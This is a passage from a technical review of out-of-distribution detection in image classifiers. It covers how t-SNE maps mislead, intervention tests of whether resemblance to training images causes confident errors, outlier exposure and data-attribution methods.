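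The LOO-map has two kinds of jump, one of which makes overlapping groups look separate. Liu and colleagues generated 500 points from two overlapping groups and moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the extra point's best position on the map jumped across a wide gap from one cluster to the other.

The forces on the point explain the jump. Put the two clusters at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ on the page, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much more similar the new picture is to the first group than to the second. Near the midpoint, apart from constant factors, the force on the new point is

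$$\frac{y_\parallel - y_\perp}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} + \frac{\varepsilon\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where $y_\parallel$ is the part of its position along the line between the clusters and $y_\perp$ is the part at right angles to that line. The term $-y_\perp$ pulls the point onto the line, and $y_\parallel$ pushes it along the line, away from the middle. A point exactly halfway is like a ball balanced on a ridge, and even a tiny $\varepsilon$ decides which way it rolls. A picture that is half cat and half truck therefore ends up looking like a clear example of one or the other. Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, where the overconfidence is that of the person reading the map.

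The other kind of jump breaks one group into fragments when the perplexity is too low. The loss then has many small dips in arbitrary places, where points get stuck and form clusters that don't exist in the data. A higher perplexity smooths out the dips, but if it is too high, real clusters may merge.

### Textures among the trucks

Liu and colleagues tested how this affects OOD inputs. They extracted the 512 features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 photographs of textures, then mapped both sets together using t-SNE with a perplexity of 100. Many of the textures stayed apart from the CIFAR-10 images, but some landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. Without the labels, a viewer would have taken these textures for ordinary members of those classes.

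In the original 512 features, the misplaced textures resembled both CIFAR-10 pictures and other textures, so the map exaggerated a resemblance that was partly real. The features came from the classifier itself, not from an independent encoder.

To find misplaced points, Liu and colleagues give each picture a *perturbation score*. They shift its embedding $x_i$ by a fixed length $\lambda$ in each of six directions, which are the three main PCA directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ and their opposites. They find the new position each time with all the other points frozen. The score is the longest move on the page:

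$$\max_{e\,\in\,\{\pm e_1,\,\pm e_2,\,\pm e_3\}} \lVert f_i(x_i+\lambda e) - y_i\rVert$$

Here $f_i$ is the LOO-map for picture $i$ and $y_i$ is its original position. The shift barely moves a picture that lies well inside a cluster, but it can send one near a jump to another cluster.

Within the three clusters, the score separated textures from CIFAR-10 pictures with an average AUROC of 0.75. Two other detectors, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, averaged 0.70 and 0.41. Liu and colleagues fitted both detectors to the mixed data, including the textures. This may have put the detectors at a disadvantage, because detectors normally learn from known pictures alone. Liu and colleagues did not compare the score with nearest-neighbour distance. Because the score's average AUROC was only 0.75, a low score doesn't prove that a point belongs where it is on the map.

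Within the three clusters (correlations of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.64), the scores also rose with the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes. Points in unstable positions therefore tended to have less confident labels. When a texture appears in the middle of the trucks, the network has often not confidently called it a truck.

Computing the exact score took 35.2 seconds per point on a laptop, so 5,000 points would take about 49 hours. Approximating the calculation and scoring only the points at the edges of clusters cuts the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 39 minutes for all 5,000. Scoring only edge points is riskier with UMAP, which tends to place outliers deep inside clusters.

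For fragments, Liu and colleagues use a *singularity score*, which measures how far a point would move after an extremely small change in its embedding. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the point. Where the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the eigenvalue is small and the score is high. As the perplexity rises, the average of the highest 5% of scores drops quickly and then levels off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near where this average levels off, which was 25, 95 and 175 for three cell datasets.

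Even then, the map is only a loose guide to distances in the embedding. For each cell, Liu and colleagues took the nearest fifth of the data and correlated distances in the original space with distances on the map. At the recommended perplexities, the median correlations for the three datasets were 0.56, 0.41 and 0.69.

### A procedure for using maps

These results suggest the following way to look for resemblance between known and unfamiliar pictures.

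1. **Include held-out known pictures.** A network may cluster its training pictures more tightly than new pictures of the same classes. Unfamiliar pictures could then look separate only because they are new. Fit one joint map to the training, held-out and unfamiliar pictures, using an independent encoder, and make a second one from the classifier's own embedding.
2. **Show confidence as well as source.** Use the shape of each point for its source and the colour for its confidence. The map can then show whether the confident errors are the ones inside the clusters. Draw the points in random order, so that one group doesn't cover another.
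3. **Repeat the map.** Start with PCA, which can't create gaps that aren't in the data. Then run t-SNE or UMAP with at least five random seeds and several perplexities or numbers of neighbours. Ignore any cluster or overlap that appears in only some of the runs.
4. **Check every apparent overlap in the full space.** For each unfamiliar picture inside a known cluster, look up its nearest-neighbour distance and its neighbours' labels. Bird C would fail this check. Check some of the isolated pictures too, since the map may have separated them from close neighbours.
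5. **Test the pattern on other pictures.** If the map suggests that confidently labelled unseen warblers gather around one known species, state that as a hypothesis and measure the distances again with photographs that were not on the map. With enough clusters, seeds and perplexities to choose from, some striking pattern will probably turn up by chance.

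## How can one show that resemblance causes the confidence?

Distances and maps can show which training pictures a confidently labelled input resembles, but not whether the resemblance causes the confidence. An intervention can test this by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same.

One can reduce the resemblance by changing the unfamiliar picture, the features the classifier learns, or the pictures it learns from. Each change also affects other things, so it needs a control, which is a change of similar size that leaves the resemblance alone. The main outcome to record is the probability the classifier gives to the class it originally named. If resemblance to that class caused the confidence, this probability should fall.

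### Removing features from the picture

The toy classifier from earlier classified the red crested bird as a cardinal with a confidence of 0.99995. Changing the bird's features one at a time gives these results.

| Edit | Cardinal logit | Blue jay logit | Confidence in "cardinal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | −3 | 0.99995 |
| Remove the red plumage | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Remove the crest | 5 | −5 | 0.99995 |
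| Remove the forked tail | 7 | −3 | 0.99995 |

The bird shares its plumage and crest with cardinals, but only the plumage causes the classifier's confidence. Removing the crest lowers the top logit without changing the confidence, so researchers who record only the top logit could mistake the crest for a cause.

The 2022 paper that introduced the familiarity hypothesis includes an experiment of this kind. Using the highest logit, its classifier of PASCAL photographs separated known objects from new ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When the researchers blurred the known objects and left the new ones unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571), so known objects without their familiar details scored almost the same as new ones.

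This shows that familiar features raise the score of known objects, but the explanation is about new ones. A blurred patch is also unusual, which alone might lower the score. Blurring a patch of background of the same size would be a good control.

The matching test would remove shared features from new objects. For the bird classifier, the CUB attribute labels could guide the edits. If an unseen bird and its predicted species both have a red crown, one edit would recolour the crown and a control edit would recolour something they don't share. It would count against resemblance if both edits lowered the confidence equally, or if the confidence stayed high after every shared attribute was removed. The second result would be weaker evidence, because the network may rely on a pattern that nobody labelled. The test would be circular if the edits were chosen by searching for whatever lowers the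 confidence most.

No published study seems to have run this test on new classes. The medical researchers who edited artefacts out of images came close, but the unfamiliar part of their images was the artefact, not the object being classified. In *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023) change an input step by step until it moves from one OOD category to another. They aim to explain why a model treats an input as OOD, which they say little work has addressed.

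*Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a way to remove the object completely by erasing the regions that matter most for the known class and filling them in from their surroundings. The background needs its own test because, in the same paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled CIFAR-100 pictures from the "sea" class as "ship" with a confidence of about 0.6.

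### Adding features instead

The reverse test starts with an unfamiliar picture and adds features of a known class. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), an algorithm altered out-of-distribution pictures to raise the network's confidence in the class it first predicted. These changes produced visible features of that class for every CIFAR-10 network tested. If familiar features cause confidence, confidence should start low and rise as those features appear.

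Two of the training methods produced networks with reasonable confidence, but two others produced networks that were overconfident even when no strong class features were visible. The overconfident networks are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which confidence requires features that a person could see, though they may have responded to patterns that people don't notice. Ordinary networks are harder to test this way, because changes too small for a person to notice can raise their confidence.

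### Strengthening a familiar feature during training

A researcher can also leave the test pictures alone and vary how much the classifier relies on a feature. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) did this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* with Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share $r$ of training birds that appeared on the matching background. At $r = 0.5$ the background carries no information about the label, and at $r = 0.9$ it is a good clue.

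They then tested the networks on water and land scenes without birds, and on unrelated pictures. The table shows the percentage of these images accepted as known (FPR@95), averaged over four runs.

| Test pictures | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land without birds | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 19.7 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 22.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 |
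| House numbers | 15.3 | 25.5 | 43.9 |

The top row rises as the explanation predicts, but the four runs varied so much (a standard deviation of about 12 points) that the rise could be due to chance. Results on the unrelated pictures got worse by 29 to 38 points, about twice the top row's rise or more. If the training had only strengthened the link between water and "waterbird", it should have affected the water and land scenes most. One possible reason is that known birds on the "wrong" background scored lower as $r$ rose, which would lower the threshold and admit more pictures of every kind.

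At $r = 0.5$ the background could not help to tell the classes apart, so the high acceptance there also needs explaining. Ming and colleagues used the energy score, which depends on the overall size of the logits. A familiar background could raise both logits equally, as the crest does in the toy classifier, which would raise the energy score but not the confidence.

The predicted labels are better evidence. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In a second task, a network learned to tell grey hair from other hair from photographs in which most grey-haired people were men. It labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. To complete the test, one would check whether these shares move towards 50% when the training removes the correlation.

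### Teaching the classifier more features

The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that training on extra classes helps a network detect new objects. A network that has to recognise more things needs more specific features, which a new object is less likely to share. The 2022 paper's CIFAR-100 experiment tested this by adding 80 classes to the training data, which raised the AUROC of the highest logit from 0.757 to 0.886. Both figures are averages over five random choices of ten known and ten new classes, and the score used only the logits of the ten known classes.

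The features did become more specialised. The researchers counted a feature as active on a picture if its activation was among the top 40% of all activations. With ordinary training, each of the 384 features was active on 20% to 65% of the known pictures. With the extra classes, five features were active on at most 2% of those pictures.

However, the network was also trained on nine times as many pictures, which may have improved its accuracy on the known classes, and accuracy and AUROC tend to rise together. The 80 classes also contained close relatives of the new ones. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in 20 groups of five, such as "large carnivores", and with a random split the chance that a new class has no group member among the 80 is about 0.1%. The network may have learned features specific to the new classes' groups. One useful control would be to add classes from unrelated groups instead.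 Another would be to add the same number of pictures of the ten known classes. If this second control gave the same gain, the likely cause would be more data rather than more varied features.

### Pushing related species apart

Lang and colleagues tried to weaken the features that related species share. Their *hierarchy-adversarial* training adds output layers that try to predict a bird's genus, family and higher groups from its embedding, and trains the encoder to make them fail. The encoder minimises

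$$\ell_{\text{species}} - \lambda\,(\ell_{\text{genus}} + \ell_{\text{family}} + \dots)$$

where each $\ell$ is the prediction error at one level and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second part. They also tried the opposite, *hierarchy-supportive* training, which rewards the encoder for making every level easy to predict. The table gives results for unseen species one hop from the training data, using the highest logit.

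| Training | Effect on distance to nearest relatives | AUROC, birds | AUROC, insects | Accuracy on known birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 0.680 | 0.753 | 67.4% |
| Hierarchy-adversarial | Farther | 0.699 | 0.766 | 67.6% |
| Hierarchy-supportive | Closer | 0.693 | 0.766 | 66.6% |

The first two rows fit the explanation, and accuracy on known birds barely changed, so a change in accuracy can't account for the gain. But if closeness to a known relative causes the high scores, supportive training should have made detection worse, and instead it helped almost as much as adversarial training. Lang and colleagues measured the distances only for birds, and supportive training also pushed more distant species farther away, which may have offset the harm. For birds, the two methods differ more in the area under the precision-recall curve (0.691 for adversarial and 0.659 for supportive,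 against 0.648 for ordinary training).

Adversarial training made detection worse for more distant classes. This suggests that the features shared within a genus or family, which make a close relative look familiar, also help to identify a plant or a mammal as unfamiliar. Because the training changes the whole embedding, its small benefit for classes one hop away is only weak evidence about the effect of any particular resemblance.

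### Training on examples of "other"

In the keyboard-and-porcupine experiment described earlier, the "other" class caught only new objects similar to its own examples. We would expect this if the network assigns each new object to whichever class shares most of its features. But Li and colleagues measured similarity with BERT, a language model, so they compared the names of the classes, not the pictures. BERT might place "mouse", one of the new classes that the network missed, near "keyboard" because of computer mice, even though the photographs show animals.

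An "other" class can also work on things that look nothing like its examples. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of apple leaves, with four disease classes and one healthy class. Adding an "other" class of 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O gave an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cars, textures and flowers. Because the known classes are all apple leaves, the network may have learned only to recognise a photograph of an apple leaf. It may also have learned some difference in how the two sets of photographs were produced. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), a network can separate its known and "other" training pictures perfectly by a detail as trivial as the resizing method, though a network that did so failed on new test sets. Leaves from another fruit tree, photographed in the same way, would be a harder test.

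The results from Shah's ordinary classifier don't fit the resemblance explanation well. To a person, flowers look far more like leaves than cars do, but the classifier's confidence was about as bad for rejecting cars (AUROC 0.482) as flowers (0.415). A typical car got slightly higher confidence than a typical leaf. As with the cat and aeroplane examples, the cars may contain the few features that separate one leaf disease from another, but Shah did not test this.

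### Outlier exposure

*Outlier exposure* uses extra pictures without adding a class. It trains the network to give equal probability to every known class on a set of outliers, by minimising

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\,\ell(f(x'), u)$$

where $x$ is a known picture with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, $u$ is the flat distribution over the classes, and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. On CIFAR-10, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that it raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence over six OOD datasets from 0.934 to 0.986. The paper attributes most of this success to overlap between the outliers and the test pictures in the network's features.

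The method did much worse when the images were larger and the classes finer, as with the bird classifier. These are the AUROCs of the highest logit on unseen birds.

| Training | Easy species | Harder species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Outliers from Places (scenes) | 0.792 | 0.738 |
| Outliers from YFCC15M (varied web photographs) | 0.752 | 0.703 |

Neither set of outliers has much in common with an unseen bird. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* that the method generalises poorly when the outliers lack diversity. But diverse outliers don't always solve the problem. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a network trained with 100 known ImageNet classes and 800 others as outliers still accepted 69.2% of unfamiliar pictures.

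Outlier exposure also affects known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, then tested it on unusual images of the known classes, such as images with noise or fog and pictures from other collections. Training with outliers lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10 points. A fall in confidence on new classes may therefore be part of a more general effect on unusual inputs.

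Even a specific fall in confidence would not identify the original cause, because a network can learn to be unsure about the outliers whatever made it confident before. The choice of outliers can make the test more informative. To test whether leaves cause the confidence on unseen warblers, one could use photographs of leaves without birds as outliers, and photographs of bare rock as a control. If confidence on the warblers falls equally in both cases, the leaves are probably not responsible.

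### Removing the nearest training pictures

The most direct way to change the resemblance is to delete the training pictures that an unfamiliar picture resembles, then train again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* shows how to do this, although it studied accuracy on known classes. For each test picture, the researchers found the closest match in ImageNet, then deleted every picture in CLIP's much larger training set that was closer to the test picture than that match.

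In the six-bird example, one could delete every training picture within 0.62 of bird A, as measured with the independent encoder, so that A has no close neighbours. *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022) describes setting each class's cut-off at the smallest distance between ImageNet's training and test pictures of that class. It measures distance with a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because in an ordinary network two pictures that look identical can have very different embeddings.

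Deletion also leaves fewer examples of the predicted species, which could lower the confidence by itself. To control for this, one can instead delete the same number of pictures of that species from among those farther from A. Both versions need several training runs, because networks differ from run to run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out that some examples change the spread of the results without changing the average (*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, 2025). The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

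| Training pictures | Mean confidence in "cardinal" for bird A, ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Without the 10 nearest cardinals | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Without 10 more distant cardinals | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Here the nearest pictures affect the confidence much more than the others do, as the explanation predicts. If the second row were also 0.94, that would count against the explanation, but not decisively, because the remaining cardinals also have red plumage and the classifier could learn the same feature from them. Deleting progressively larger groups would show whether the confidence ever falls faster than in the control.

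### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining once for every training picture is usually too expensive, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Data-attribution methods estimate the result instead. An influence function starts from the effect of giving one training picture $z$ slightly more weight. For a network with $n$ training pictures, the estimated change in the probability $p$ of the predicted class after deleting $z$ is

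$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla p^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

where $\nabla p$ and $\nabla\ell(z)$ describe how the probability and the training error on $z$ respond to small changes in the network's weights, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training error, averaged over the pictures. A large negative value means that the prediction depends on $z$.

Attribution often tracks the error on a test input. Measuring that error requires a correct label, and an input from a new class has none among the classes the classifier can choose from. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the model's own prediction as the label, and treats the input as anomalous if no sample from a trusted set can explain that prediction. This is close to what a test of resemblance needs, but the method's purpose is to detect abnormal behaviour. As of December 2026, no published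 study appears to use attribution to explain confident predictions on new classes.

Such a study could compare the most influential training pictures with the nearest ones in an independent embedding. Little overlap would be evidence against overall resemblance as the cause, though a single shared feature could still be responsible. Overlap with the nearest pictures in the *classifier's* embedding would be much weaker evidence for resemblance, because for the weights of the last layer, $\nabla\ell(z)$ is proportional to the embedding of $z$. The influence formula therefore tends to give higher scores to pictures whose embeddings point the same way as the new one.

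The estimates also need checking. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes two checks: removing the top-ranked pictures to see how much the prediction changes, and planting pictures that teach the network a false association to see whether the method finds them. The second could be adapted to the bird classifier by adding a small blue dot to a known fraction of the cardinal photographs, training the network, and then adding the same dot to unseen birds. If the network's confidence that these birds are cardinals rises with that fraction, and a green dot has no such effect, the shared dot is the cause. This would show that a shared feature can produce confident errors, but not that plumage or leaves produce the errors that occur naturally.
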